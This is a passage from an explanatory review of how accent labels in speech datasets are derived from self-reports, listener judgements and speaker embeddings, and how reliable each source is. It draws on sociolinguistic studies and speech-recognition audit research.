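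Quené and Orr (2014), in *Long-term convergence of speech rhythm in L1 and L2 English*, tested this on the 18 students who had completed all five recordings by then. They chose rhythm because native English speakers weaken unstressed syllables more than Dutch speakers do. In "chairman", for example, the native speakers reduced the second syllable to little more than "m'n", while Dutch students tended to give it a full vowel. The researchers measured how often loudness peaked in each sentence relative to its number of syllables. On average, it peaked about once every three syllables, which matches the share of stressed syllables in the test sentences.

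Over the three years, the three native speakers moved towards the rhythm of the non-native majority, while the 15 non-native speakers did not change. People usually expect learners to gradually sound more native instead, but this finding rests on only three people. Quené and Orr also report in their summary that differences between speakers shrank over time, although the decrease was not statistically significant and a model without this decrease fitted about as well.

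The students' answers about their native languages changed too. On the form they filled in at the start, 15 of the 18 named Dutch, the others named Russian, Vietnamese and German, and nobody named English. On the form at the end, three students also counted themselves as native speakers of English, and they appear to be the three on whom the main result depends. Quené and Orr see no contradiction, because many of the students have parents with different languages and grew up in a country with yet another. Some may have given only one language the first time. But a researcher with only the first form would have had no native English group to study, and the three students began calling themselves native speakers of English over the same period in which their rhythm became less typical of native English.

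Other features hardly changed. In *Long-term phonetic convergence vs. speaker-specificity*, Sebregts, Vriesendorp and colleagues measured creaky voice, a low, rattling way of speaking often associated with young American women, in 29 Dutch women from the first intake. It became slightly more common over the three years, but the women differed greatly and did not become more alike. Each kept to roughly her own level in both languages. The evidence for a single campus accent is therefore weak, and a student's accent can change in one respect while staying the same in another.

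### Moving to a new region

People who move between English-speaking places already know the language but still have to learn the local pronunciation. In *Dialect Acquisition*, Chambers (1992) studied six young Canadians from two families who moved to southern England in 1983 and 1984. He proposed eight principles for how newcomers adapt, including that they pick up local words sooner than local pronunciations. A Canadian teenager may therefore start saying "lorry" while still sounding Canadian.

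Newcomers vary a lot in how much of the local accent they acquire. Siegel (2010), in *Differential attainment*, focuses on the age at which they start and the complexity of what they have to learn. For example, people in southern England use a long vowel in "grass" but a short one in "gas". A Canadian who moves there has to learn many such words one at a time, and may end up with a southern vowel in some and a Canadian one in the rest.

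*How'd you get that accent?* (2007) follows three Canadian children in England over six years and tracks one sound, the "t" in words like "putting", which Canadians often pronounce much as in "pudding". All three children eventually sounded local, but their use of the British pronunciation increased gradually. An accent label based on birthplace would have been right when they arrived and wrong six years later. For much of the time between, either "Canadian" or "British" would have been partly true.

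A new accent does not always replace the old one. Siegel (2010), in *Acquiring a second dialect*, distinguishes replacive acquisition, where the new variety takes over, from additive acquisition, where the speaker keeps both. Tolu's profile would list Lagos and London either way, so an auditor could not tell from it whether she still uses a Lagos accent on the phone to her grandmother.

A local accent can be new. Kerswill and Williams (2000), in *Creating a New Town koine*, describe a mixed variety developing among children in Milton Keynes, an English new town designated in 1967. A mother who moved there as an adult and a daughter who grew up there could both reasonably write "Milton Keynes" as their label and sound quite different.

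### Adjusting to the listener

An accent can also change within a day. The social psychologist Howard Giles developed accommodation theory in the 1970s to explain why. People often speak more like the person they are talking to, which reduces the social distance between them, and sometimes speak less like that person to emphasise a difference. Nimmi, a 43-year-old Londoner with family and business ties in India, described the first kind of shift: "when I'm in India my English is different."

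Speakers address different listeners in different datasets. A Common Voice contributor reads sentences to a computer, while an EdAcc speaker chats with a friend. The same person could therefore sound different in each, even if they gave the same accent label in both.

But in *Style Repertoire and Social Change in British Asian English* (2011), the source of Nimmi's remark, Sharma found that some people changed their accents dramatically between listeners while others hardly changed them at all. Sharma concludes that accommodation alone cannot explain the difference, and looks instead at each speaker's repertoire, the range of ways of speaking they can draw on.

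### Four speakers in Southall

Two researchers spent nine months in Southall, a West London town with a large Punjabi community. They interviewed 74 people and asked some of them to record themselves in as many situations as possible without a researcher present. Sharma's analysis covers people born in Britain and a few who arrived as children.

Sharma first looked only at interviews with 24 of the speakers. She counted how often they pronounced "t" with the tongue pulled back, as in Punjabi but not in other British varieties of English. Younger men often used this pronunciation, but younger women hardly ever did. This evidence suggested that young women had given up the Punjabi sound for a more prestigious one.

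The self-recordings were evidence against this. For four main speakers, Sharma counted Indian and British versions of four sounds: "t", "l" at the end of a syllable, and the vowels in "face" and "goat".

| Speaker | Accent in different settings | Network diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Anwar, 41 | Ranges from entirely Indian to almost entirely British | 0.81 |
| Simran, 49 | Mostly British with some Indian features, with little change | 0.58 |
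| Ravinder, 20 | Always a mixture, with moderate change | 0.65 |
| Namrita, 28 | Entirely British in three settings, mixed at home | 0.82 |

Namrita was one of the young women who seemed to have lost the Punjabi sound, but she told the interviewer that she uses an Indian accent when speaking English to her parents and it comes "very very naturally". Anwar sounded largely British on the phone to a white sales representative and largely Indian with the Indian interviewer. Simran spoke nearly the same way to that interviewer and to her white working-class neighbours.

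The last column of the table measures how varied each person's social life is. Sharma asked people to name their contacts, sorted these into groups such as family, school friends and colleagues, and applied an index that biologists use for the diversity of species:

$$D = 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the person's contacts who belong to group $i$, and $n$ is the number of groups. A person with twenty contacts scores 0.8 if they are divided evenly among five groups and 0.5 if they are divided evenly between two. Anwar and Namrita, who switch most, have the highest scores. Sharma attributes this to their taking part in several social worlds, which gives people both the opportunity and the need to develop separate ways of speaking. Older men like Anwar did business with India but also had to pass as British at a time of open racial hostility. Younger women studied and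 worked outside the community more than younger men did.

This explanation is plausible but based on very few people. Sharma adds four supporting speakers with broadly similar patterns, but they were not all recorded in the same settings. Simran recorded herself in only two, and neither of the younger men recorded himself with a white listener. The study cannot establish how many British Asians have two accents, but it does show that one recording can badly misrepresent someone who does. Namrita sounded most British in an interview, so the label "British" would describe that recording well, but a voice assistant in her parents' kitchen would have to process a different accent.

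Speakers don't have to lose one accent to gain another. Sharma and Sankaran (2011), in *Cognitive and social forces in dialect shift*, compared the Punjabi "t" with the London glottal stop, the catch in the throat that replaces the "t" in "butter". They found that keeping the first and acquiring the second depend on different factors. A single scale from "Indian" to "British" therefore can't describe everyone in Southall, since a person may have strong features of both.

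### Accent names and identity

Sanabria and colleagues wrote that the names people give their accents are tied to identity. A long-standing sociolinguistic explanation comes from Robert Le Page and Andrée Tabouret-Keller's 1985 book *Acts of Identity*, which draws on research in Caribbean creole-speaking communities. They proposed that people try to speak like the groups they want to identify with at a given moment, and unlike the groups they want to keep at a distance. People can do this only if they can recognise the groups, have enough contact with them to learn how they speak, are motivated enough, and can change their own speech. Many older women in Southall, for example, had too little contact with people outside the community to develop a separate British style.

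A speaker can report an accent on a form without the contact with the group or the talent for pronunciation needed to acquire it. A woman whose parents came from Jamaica may call her accent Jamaican because she feels she belongs there, even if she grew up in Leeds and had little chance to learn it. Her answer would sincerely express her sense of identity, but it would be a poor guide to how she pronounces her vowels.

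The linguistic anthropologist Asif Agha explains how such names come to refer to kinds of people. In a process he calls "enregisterment", a community learns to recognise certain features of speech as a distinct way of speaking and to associate them with a type of person. His best-known example is Received Pronunciation. Only a small part of the population spoke it, but pronunciation guides, novels, schools and later radio taught the rest of the country to recognise it as the accent of the educated upper class.

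In one study, a Southall family had an affectionate, mocking name for Indian English, "but-but", pronounced with the Punjabi "t". Rita, a young woman in the same study, said she talks to her mother like a "freshie", slang for a recent immigrant. Both names evoke a kind of person as well as a way of speaking. Rita could use every feature she associates with a freshie and still not want a dataset to label her "freshie" or "Indian".

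### What people in Norwich thought they said

Even when people try to describe only their pronunciation, they make mistakes, and different groups make different ones. The classic evidence is in Trudgill (1972), *Sex, covert prestige and linguistic change in the urban British English of Norwich*. In 1968 Trudgill recorded a random sample of 60 people in Norwich. Half of them also took a self-evaluation test, in which they heard 12 words read aloud in two or more pronunciations and marked the one closest to their own. For example, they could choose between "tune" with a "y" sound before the vowel, as in Received Pronunciation, and the local version, which sounds more like "toon".

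Trudgill then compared the answers with what each person did in casual speech. The table gives the percentage who claimed a more standard or a more local pronunciation than the one they mostly used:

| Sound | Men, more standard | Men, more local | Women, more standard | Women, more local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "y" in "tune" | 0% | 6% | 29% | 7% |
| Vowel in "ear" | 22% | 50% | 68% | 14% |
| Vowel in "road" | 12% | 54% | 25% | 18% |
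| Vowel in "gate" | 22% | 28% | 43% | 0% |

The share of people who accurately reported their own pronunciation ranged from 94% of men for "tune" to 18% of women for "ear". When men were wrong, they usually claimed to sound more local than they did. Women more often claimed to sound more standard. In an earlier New York test by William Labov, people who were wrong mostly claimed to sound more standard than they did. Of those who seldom pronounced the "r" in words like "car", 62% said they normally did.

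Trudgill attributes the men's answers to covert prestige, a value that people attach to working-class speech but rarely admit to. Norwich residents told him things like "I talk horrible", yet many men privately preferred the local forms. Middle-class men under-reported about as much as working-class men, so class loyalty alone does not explain the answers.

The percentages are rough. The test included only about 30 people, so a single person can shift a figure by several points. One or a few words also represented every word with the same sound. Trudgill classified people by the form they used more than half the time, so a man who used the standard form six times in ten and reported the local one was counted as wrong, although he used both.

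The test also asked about single sounds, not accent names. A man can be wrong about his vowel in "road" and still be right that he has a Norwich accent. But if people misreport their accents as they misreported these sounds, men with fairly standard speech would label themselves "Norwich" and women with strong local accents would not. Recruiting more speakers would not correct this systematic error, which could also distort comparisons between men and women who share a label.

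### The status of 38 accent names

Accent names have a status of their own, even when nobody hears the accent. Sharma, Levon and Ye, in *50 years of British accent bias*, asked 821 adults across the UK to rate 38 names for prestige and pleasantness on scales from 1 to 7. The survey was part of a larger project, and Accent Bias in Britain's *Methodology overview* describes separate studies that used recordings. In this one, people saw only the names. Some of the average ratings were:

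| Accent name | Prestige | Pleasantness |
|---|---|---|
| Queen's English | 5.59 | 4.83 |
| Received Pronunciation | 5.23 | 4.85 |
| The respondent's own accent | 4.37 | 4.54 |
| Edinburgh | 4.34 | 4.44 |
| Scottish | 4.12 | 4.38 |
| Estuary | 4.10 | 3.96 |
| Glasgow | 3.46 | 3.66 |
| Indian | 3.38 | 3.54 |
| Essex | 3.22 | 3.22 |
| Birmingham | 3.20 | 3.30 |

Some speakers could truthfully choose between accent labels with quite different ratings. A Glaswegian could write "Scottish" or "Glasgow", and "Scottish" is rated as more prestigious. Somebody from the Essex side of the Thames estuary could choose "Estuary" or "Essex", whose ratings are almost a full point apart.

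These attitudes have barely changed in fifty years. Giles asked 177 teenagers and children to rate 16 accent names in 1969, and another team surveyed 5,010 people in 2004. The 14 names that appear in all three surveys rank in nearly the same order for prestige. Individuals still disagree widely, with standard deviations of around 1.5 points. Black and Asian respondents rated most ethnic minority accents significantly higher than white respondents did.

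Sharma and colleagues measured attitudes to names, so their results don't show that anyone avoids writing "Birmingham" on a form. The results for the men in Norwich suggest that some people would choose a less prestigious name over a more prestigious one.

### "Native speaker"

Instead of asking people to name their accent, researchers often ask whether they are native speakers, which seems simpler. Cheng, Burgess and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Problematic Concept of Native Speaker in Psycholinguistics* that this question is less reliable than it looks because the term mixes a person's language history, proficiency and identity. One research team counted people as native speakers of Swedish only if they had spoken nothing else at home as children, had gone to school only in Swedish, and had always lived where Swedish was the majority language. In a Dene Tha community in Alberta, by contrast,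 young people may consider themselves native speakers because they belong to the community, whether or not they are fluent.

Cheng and colleagues illustrate the problem with profiles of people researchers may meet. One of them, Amy, was born in Hong Kong, moved to Toronto at two, and first heard English regularly at preschool, at three. Now 23, she uses English for almost everything except talking to her parents. She doesn't feel fluent in Cantonese, and she doesn't fully identify as a native speaker of either language. EdAcc's rule, which counts any language acquired before five as a first language, would probably give her two. Cheng and colleagues also discuss a proposal with a cut-off at three, which would make English a borderline case.

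Leela grew up in Kerala speaking Malayalam, went to an English-medium school from the age of four, and mixes the two languages every day. She doesn't feel proficient in any language. On a form with a field for native language, she might write Malayalam, write both languages or leave it blank, and a researcher would learn little about her English pronunciation from any of these answers.

People can also change their minds, as the three students in Utrecht apparently did. *The Notion of the Native Speaker Put to the Test*, an editorial introducing recent research on the term, notes that speakers modify what "first language" means. Listeners also tend to rate the same recording as more native when they see a white face with it.

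Cheng and colleagues recommend that researchers drop the term "native speaker" and ask for the specific information they need, such as the age at which someone learned English or how often they use it. They argue from examples and other people's studies, and don't estimate how often "native" puts someone in the wrong group. But if self-declared native speakers had a lower word error rate than everyone else in a dataset, an auditor still would not know whether early learning, daily use or the confidence to claim the label explained the difference, and each would call for a different response.

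### Speakers with one stable accent

Many people keep a recognisable regional accent for life, and nothing in these studies contradicts this. The researchers mostly went where they expected accents to mix: an international campus, families who had emigrated, and a town with decades of immigration. Only Trudgill sampled a local population at random, in one English city in 1968. The studies therefore explain how a person can acquire more than one accent, but they do not estimate how many people do.

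People with a stable accent still sound different in different situations. Trudgill also counted how often people in Norwich said "walkin'" instead of "walking". Among the poorest group, the local form made up 29% of cases when they read lists of words, 66% when they read a passage, 98% in formal conversation and 100% in casual conversation. "Norwich" would be a reasonable label for them in all four situations. But a dataset of people reading aloud would contain a milder version of the accent than the one they use with friends, so an audit based on it could underestimate a recogniser's errors in ordinary conversation.

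A single label is most reliable for someone who grew up in a region, still lives there, and speaks the same variety at home, at work and with friends. It can also suit people who moved as young children and whose new accent has replaced the old one, if the label refers to where they learned their present accent rather than where they were born. Simran also has one fairly stable accent, which a label such as "British Asian, London" would describe but "British" or "Indian" would not.

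No single accent label fits Anwar or Namrita, because their accents depend on the setting. To include them, an auditor would have to label each recording separately and note who the speaker was talking to.

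## Listening tests of accent labels

An auditor could label each of Anwar's recordings separately by playing them to other people and asking which accent they hear. Listeners judge the recording rather than the speaker's life history, so they might notice that he sounds Indian in one call and British in the next. They also have less reason than he does to care which label he gets. But experiments since the 1990s show that listeners make errors too.

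### Placing American speakers by ear

Cynthia Clopper and David Pisoni, at Indiana University, asked undergraduates to identify where other Americans came from. They used TIMIT recordings of 66 men in their twenties, 11 from each of six regions. The students heard a man read a sentence and chose one of the six regions, without being told whether they were right. The two sentences were "She had your dark suit in greasy wash water all year" and "Don't ask me to carry an oily rag like that."

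*Linguistic Experience and the Perceptual Classification of Dialect Variation* (Clopper, 2004) reports that students asked which of six American regions a speaker came from were right about 30% of the time, compared with about 17% for random guessing. They broadly distinguished New England, the South, and the Midwest and West, but confused regions within these areas, so they might take a Midwesterner for a Westerner. They probably also missed the broad area fairly often, since a listener who always got it right and then guessed within it would score 50%.

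Clopper and Pisoni measured the men's pronunciation in the recordings and found seven features that helped to predict each man's region. The students used four of these, including the missing "r" in a New Englander's "dark", but they also relied on 12 other features that were poor guides to where these men came from.

The test scored students' answers against the region where each TIMIT speaker grew up. If a man from Boston had lost his accent at college in California, a student who placed him in the West would be marked wrong, but might have described his speech correctly. The 30% therefore measures agreement between two imperfect sources, the students' judgments and TIMIT's labels, and some of the disagreement may come from TIMIT's labels.

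Listeners elsewhere have scored about the same or higher. In a Welsh study that Clopper describes, teenage boys correctly placed about 30% of speakers overall and 45% of those from their own region. Dutch listeners correctly placed 40% of Dutch men, and British listeners correctly placed 52% of British men. *Feature attention and accent recognition* (2025) reports accuracy ranging from 30% or less to above 90% on tests with a fixed list of answers. These scores depend heavily on how many answers the list offers and how different the accents are, so they can't be ranked against one another.

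Listeners' advantage in identifying accents from their own region is hard to interpret. *The Role of Acoustic Distance and Sociolinguistic Knowledge in Dialect Identification* (2018) gives two possible explanations. Listeners may know their local accent better, or they may choose it more often. A listener from Swansea who always answered "Swansea" would get every Swansea speaker right and everyone else wrong.

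### Listeners who have moved

People who have lived in several places may judge accents better. In *Homebodies and army brats* (2004), Clopper and Pisoni compared listeners who had lived in at least three states with listeners who had lived only in Indiana, and the first group did slightly better.

The advantage did not recur in Clopper and Pisoni's next study, *Effects of region of origin and geographic mobility on perceptual dialect categorization* (2006). They compared four groups of listeners from the Northern or Midland United States who had either moved between dialect regions or stayed in one. Neither where the listeners came from nor whether they had moved significantly affected their accuracy.

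Where listeners had lived affected which accents they confused. Clopper's dissertation reports that Northern listeners heard more similarity between Northern and Midland speakers than Midland listeners did, while Midland listeners heard more similarity between Midland and Southern speakers. People who had moved were less affected by where they came from. If one auditor hired annotators only in Chicago and another only in Indianapolis, the two teams could be equally accurate but confuse different accents.

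Training helps somewhat. In another experiment, Clopper and Pisoni gave listeners less than half an hour of practice and told them the right answer after each attempt. Some listeners heard one speaker per region and others heard three. Those who heard three found the practice harder but did better afterwards with new speakers, probably because they had learned more about the accents and less about particular voices. An auditor could train annotators in the same way, but they would learn to reproduce whatever labels the auditor treated as correct.

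### Learners and their own disguised voices

Speakers can also judge recordings of themselves, but people who recognise their own voice may be flattering or modest in their judgements. Mitterer, Eger and Reinisch (2020) avoided this problem in *My English sounds better than yours* by disguising the voices.

In one study, researchers recorded 24 German women, all current or former students at the University of Munich, reading 60 English sentences. They then made the women sound like men by lowering the pitch to about 59% of the original and the vocal tract resonances to about 82%, which left the pronunciation and rhythm unchanged. Four to eight weeks later, each woman heard her own disguised sentences mixed with those of three other women and graded the pronunciation of each sentence from 1 (best) to 6, as in German schools.

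The women gave their own sentences an average mark of 2.09 and other people's 2.59 (lower is better). Differences in skill cannot explain this, because the women gave their own recordings better marks than the others gave those same recordings. Phonetically trained raters had sorted the speakers into quarters by skill beforehand, and the bias was equivalent to moving up about one quarter. A woman in the middle of the group would therefore think she sounded better than three out of four of the others.

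Only three women said they had recognised themselves, and leaving them out made no difference. But when the researchers asked afterwards how much each voice sounded like their own, the women rated their own disguised voice as clearly more similar than the others, so some may have had a vague sense of familiarity during the main test. That would fit one explanation Mitterer and colleagues offer, that people come to like what they hear often. Another is that people understand their own accent more easily and mistake this for better pronunciation.

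The finding matters most for accent labels when speakers report how strong their accent is. Some Common Voice contributors wrote "mild" or "little bit", and these answers could easily understate the strength of their accents. If all learners overrate themselves by the same amount, their answers would still rank them roughly correctly by accent strength. But an auditor couldn't safely group speakers who called their own accents "mild" with speakers whose accents a listener had called "mild".

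The study gives no reason to doubt that these women would correctly call their accent German. It also covers a narrow group, none of whom had lived in an English-speaking country for more than six months. In Trudgill's self-evaluation test, many Norwich men made the opposite mistake and claimed to sound less standard than they did, so an auditor can't correct self-reports by subtracting a single bias.

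### Hearing what one expects

The women in Munich were otherwise good judges. Eighteen of the 24 ranked the other three speakers in the same order as the trained raters. The women also knew nothing about the speakers, which matters because a belief about who is talking can change what people hear.

In 1999, the linguist Nancy Niedzielski played listeners sentences by a woman from Detroit and asked them to pick, from six computer-generated vowels, the one closest to hers. Half thought she was from Detroit and half thought she was from Canada. According to Clopper's account, the listeners who thought she was Canadian usually picked the vowel she had actually used. Those who thought she was from Detroit usually picked a standard American vowel, even though several vowels in Detroit have shifted away from the standard. Michigan residents tend to think their English is the most correct in the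 country, which may be why they didn't expect someone from Detroit to have a local accent.

*Linguistic Processing of Accented Speech Across the Lifespan* (2012), a research review, describes an experiment in which a cue as indirect as a stuffed toy associated with a particular place shifted how listeners classified vowels. Later attempts to produce such effects have sometimes failed, so their size and reliability are uncertain. Still, hiding the speaker's own label from annotators is an easy precaution. If annotators can see that a speaker wrote "Canadian", their agreement is poor evidence that the label is right.

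Beliefs about nationality and ethnicity can have a similar effect. The communication researcher Donald Rubin has studied this mostly with American undergraduates and foreign teaching assistants. In his 1992 experiment, students heard a lecture in standard American English and saw a photograph of either a white or an Asian woman. Those who saw the Asian woman tended to hear a more foreign accent and remember less of the lecture, although the recording was the same.

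*The power of prejudice in accent perception* (Rubin, 2012) reviews about ten related studies and reports that most of them also found a loss of comprehension. In the 1992 study, an Asian face may have led students to assume that the lecturer was foreign, so race and nationality were hard to separate. A later experiment separated them by using lecturers presented as African American, Asian American, white American, Nigerian, Chinese and Danish. Believing that the speaker was foreign lowered comprehension scores by 11%, while race had no significant effect on comprehension or accent ratings.

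Nationality explained only 6% of the variation in those accent ratings. Students' ratings of the lecturer's attractiveness explained 17%, but this is weaker evidence of a cause, since students who liked a lecturer may have rated both looks and accent generously. In another study, older adults watched a health care aide whom the researchers presented as either Mexican or Anglo-American. The voice was the same, but they thought the aide sounded more American when presented as Anglo-American. They understood the health message equally well in both cases.

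Rubin concludes that accent ratings always partly reflect what listeners expect, however well trained the listeners are. He adds that the bias can be favourable, since people who spend much time with non-native speakers may judge them leniently. In *Effects of Talker Order on Accent Ratings* (2019), Vaughn and Baese-Berk point out that the order of the tasks can also change a rating, though researchers often treat ratings as a stable property of the speaker.

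### Three annotators and 50 podcast recordings

Data from *SPARC* (Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how much podcast transcripts reveal about more than 12,500 speakers, show how far people agree when they have only two accents to choose from. An automatic classifier labelled 77 to 78% of the speakers as North American and no more than 6% as having any other single accent, so the researchers reduced the labels to "North American" and "Other".

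To check the labels, three people each judged 50 recordings, chosen to balance the two categories. The researchers did the same for sex and for three age groups:

| Judgement | Agreement between annotators | Kappa | Classifier's agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 94–98% | 0.920 | 98% |
| Accent | 80–82% | 0.613 | 88% |
| Age group | 60–76% | 0.489 | 64% |

Kappa measures how much people agree beyond what chance would produce, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. With two equally common answers, people guessing at random would agree half the time, so 81% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.62.

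This agreement isn't very high for such a broad choice. The annotators disagreed about nearly one recording in five, even though they didn't have to tell Scottish from Irish or Nigerian from Kenyan. Speakers like Tolu, who has lived in both London and Toronto, are probably harder to place than most. With only 50 recordings, each one changes the figures by two percentage points.

Taking the majority answer could make the labels much better or hardly better at all. If each annotator were right 90% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, any two would agree on 82% of recordings and the majority would be right about 97% of the time. But if all three shared a prejudice about a certain kind of voice, they would make the same mistakes, and a vote wouldn't correct them. The agreement figures are compatible with either case. The podcasters never described their own accents, so the figures also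 can't be used to determine whether listeners or speakers give better labels. Tsaprazlis and colleagues treat the check as a measure of perception, not of the speakers' true demographics.

### Choosing a label for the audit's question

Speakers describe their own accents using everything they know about their past, while listeners judge how one recording sounds to them, so auditors can't simply use listeners' labels to correct speakers' own. If Tolu writes "Nigerian" and an annotator in London writes "British", both may be right, and the auditor has to decide which label suits the audit.

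Listeners' judgements are suitable accent labels for an audit of how people treat a voice. In a housing experiment that Clopper describes, one man left messages for landlords in five neighbourhoods around San Francisco, using Standard American English, African American English or Chicano English. He got about the same number of appointments everywhere with Standard American English, but fewer in neighbourhoods with fewer minority residents when he used either of the other two. The landlords could respond only to what they heard, so his own label for his accent would not have helped to explain the result. Because such an audit is partly meant to measure listeners' expectations, the listeners who judge the accents should resemble the people who make the real decisions, and should see a name or photograph only if those people would.

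A speech recogniser works from the sound alone, so for an audit of its errors, labels from several listeners who hear only the recording are usually a better starting point than self-descriptions, especially for people who change their accent between settings. But the features listeners notice may not be the ones that cause errors. Mitterer and colleagues stress that a speaker with a strong accent can be fully intelligible, and they compare intelligibility to word error rate, since both depend on recognising the intended words. An auditor could also ask listeners to write down what they hear. If listeners correctly transcribe nearly every word from speakers the recogniser often gets wrong, poor recordings are unlikely to fully explain the errors.

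Self-description is the right choice when an auditor wants a community's own account of how well a product serves it. For example, people who consider their accent Jamaican may report that a voice assistant keeps failing them. If a listener moves half of them into a "British" group, the Jamaican group loses people whose experience the audit was meant to cover.

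## Comparing labels with recordings

Listeners' expectations can distort their judgements, and few auditors could pay several people to listen to every recording in a large dataset. A computer can compare thousands of recordings much more cheaply. If the people labelled "Scottish" sound like each other and unlike everyone else, the label probably captures something about their pronunciation. However, many of the models used for these comparisons were trained to recognise Scottish accents using the same kind of label.

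### From recordings to embeddings

A researcher who wants to compare a speaker's label with their recordings usually goes through four steps:

1. A neural network converts each short slice of a recording, a fraction of a second long, into a list of numbers.
2. Averaging these lists gives one embedding for the whole recording, often with about a thousand numbers.
3. Averaging the embeddings of all the speaker's recordings gives one embedding for the speaker.
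4. The researcher measures how close the speaker is to other people with the same label and to people with different labels.

A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A researcher can average the embeddings of all speakers labelled "Irish" to find the group's centre, then check whether each of those speakers is closer to it than to any other group's centre. The average should leave out the speaker being checked, because in a group of two or three people, anyone will be close to an average that includes them.

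The silhouette score measures how well a speaker fits their group:

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

Here $a$ is the speaker's average distance from others with the same label, and $b$ is their average distance from the nearest other group. If an Irish speaker is 4 units from the other Irish speakers and 5 from the Scottish ones, the score is 0.2. If the distances are reversed, the score is −0.2, and the label does not match the recordings.

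The third step can hide how much a speaker's accent varies between recordings. Anwar, in Southall, sounded Indian in some recordings and British in others. His average could lie halfway between the two groups, even if none of his recordings did. An auditor who looked only at the average could not tell him apart from someone who always speaks with a mixed accent.

Embeddings also reflect a person's voice, microphone and surroundings, so, as with EdAcc's plot, speakers can be close together for reasons other than accent.

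### Why a plot can exaggerate clusters

Embeddings with a thousand dimensions can't be plotted directly, so researchers often reduce them to two with t-SNE, as Sanabria and colleagues did for EdAcc. For each recording, t-SNE converts the distances to all the others into probabilities that they are neighbours. It then moves the points on a flat plot until the neighbours there match the original ones as closely as possible.

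Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that the same t-SNE plot can come from strongly separated or barely separated data, because adding the same amount to every squared distance does not change the result. Suppose speakers with the same accent are 1 unit apart and speakers with different accents are 2 units apart. The squared distances are 1 and 4, and the silhouette score is 0.5. Adding 100 makes the squared distances 101 and 104, so everyone is about 10 units from everyone else and the silhouette score falls to about 0.01. t-SNE can still draw both datasets as the same two neat clusters.

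Bergam and colleagues proved that t-SNE cannot show one point as extremely far from all the others, and in their experiments distant outliers often ended up inside a cluster. A speaker who sounds unlike anyone else in the dataset could therefore look like a typical member of a group.

Earlier work showed that t-SNE reveals clusters when they are well separated in the data, so t-SNE plots are useful for exploring. But a researcher who claims that accent labels match the recordings should report a score calculated from the original embeddings.

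### Native languages as accent labels

African accents are a good test because so many speakers grow up with several languages. For *AfriSpeech-200*, Olatunji, Afonja and colleagues (2023) collected 200 hours of English read aloud by 2,463 people in 13 countries, with 120 accent labels. The labels come from a free-text question about the speaker's native tongue, so English labelled "Yoruba" is from someone who gave that answer. Some people answered "French", "English" or "South African English", and others gave a combination. The researchers standardised the answers, imperfectly by their own account, and had no native-speaker reviewers for most of the languages.

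As a result, "Zulu" and "isiZulu", two names for the same language, remained separate labels. This accident gives a rough idea of how large an error gap can be when the difference between two labels means nothing:

| Recogniser | WER, "Zulu" | WER, "isiZulu" |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 22.3% | 18.2% |
| Microsoft Azure | 32.9% | 25.4% |
| Amazon | 34.5% | 29.2% |
| Google | 47.7% | 40.6% |

All four recognisers did worse on recordings labelled "Zulu", by four to eight percentage points. The test set has 156 recordings with that label and 88 with the other, so a few difficult speakers or a larger share of medical sentences might explain the difference. If the labels had been "Zulu" and "Xhosa", an auditor could easily have reported the same gap as a difference between accents.

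### Speakers who named two languages

In *AccentFold*, Owodunni, Yadavalli and colleagues (2024) used these recordings to map how the accents relate to one another. They trained a model to do three things at once: transcribe the speech, choose the speaker's accent label from 71 options, and decide whether the text was medical. Transcription had a weight of 70% in training and accent 20%. They then took each recording's embedding from the model's last shared layer and used the median embedding for each accent as its centre.

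The researchers trained the model partly to tell the labels apart, so separate clusters are expected. Their arrangement is more informative, because accents from the same region or language family tended to lie close together even though the model had no information about either. For example, Nigerian accents were closer to Ghanaian accents than to those of Kenya, Uganda, Rwanda or South Africa.

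Some speakers had named two languages. Recordings labelled "Igbo and Yoruba" fell between the Igbo and Yoruba clusters, and those labelled "Yoruba, Hausa" fell between the Yoruba and Hausa clusters. The label "Yoruba, Hausa" did not appear in AfriSpeech-200's training set, so the model had not learned it as a separate category. This suggests that speakers who named two languages were describing something audible, and that a researcher who kept only the first answer would lose this information.

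But there are only 43 "Igbo and Yoruba" recordings and 89 "Yoruba, Hausa" ones. Speakers in the test set made about eight recordings each on average, so these could come from very few people. A recording may also fall between two clusters either because the speaker has features of both accents or because the speaker has too few features of either for the model to classify it. Owodunni and colleagues base this finding on t-SNE plots, which they warn readers to interpret with caution.

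They also examined the recordings of people whose answers seemed odd. Eleven speakers in Nigeria had written "English". Their recordings all fell among those of speakers from the south-east of the country, but the centre of the group was closest to Berom, a language of central Nigeria. The two results differ because a group's centre can be far from all of its members. Another 20 speakers had written "pidgin", and their recordings were closest to Ijaw, Delta, Edo and other accents from areas where pidgin is common.

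Owodunni and colleagues suggest that these groupings shed light on the speakers' "possible true accent labels", but that goes too far for the 11 who wrote "English". Someone who grew up in Enugu speaking English at home would be right to give it as their native tongue, and could still sound like neighbours who grew up speaking Igbo. Changing the label to "Igbo" would imply that they speak Igbo, which they may not. The embeddings are more convincing as a way to find duplicate labels, such as "luo" and "dholuo" or "swahili" and "kiswahili", because a researcher can confirm the match in a reference book.

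The embeddings also had a practical use. For each of 41 accents that appear only in the test set, Owodunni and colleagues chose 20 other accents and trained a speech recogniser on them. They compared three ways of choosing:

| How they chose the 20 accents | Average WER |
|---|---|
| Most similar embeddings | 33.2% |
| Geographically closest | 34.8% |
| At random | 36.7% |

The 4.6% improvement they report is relative to choosing accents by geography, and amounts to 1.6 percentage points. They fixed the number of accents but not the number of recordings, so choosing by similarity might have worked better partly because it favored accents with more data. Still, the result is some evidence that the embeddings capture more about pronunciation than geography does.

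### Classifiers that recognise voices

The best-known comparison of labels and recordings for Common Voice seems at first to support almost all of the speakers' labels. In *CommonAccent*, Zuluaga-Gomez, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on recordings with 16 self-reported English accents. The best classifier gave the same label as the speaker for 97% of test recordings. On their t-SNE plot, the United States is next to Canada, Australia is next to New Zealand, and England, Wales and Scotland are close together.

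In *AccentBox*, Zhong, Richmond and colleagues (2024) examined the code and found that some speakers were in both the training and test sets. A classifier trained on 200 recordings of a man labelled "Scottish" can label his next recording by recognising his voice, without having learned anything about Scottish accents. This would work just as well if the researchers had assigned each speaker's label at random.

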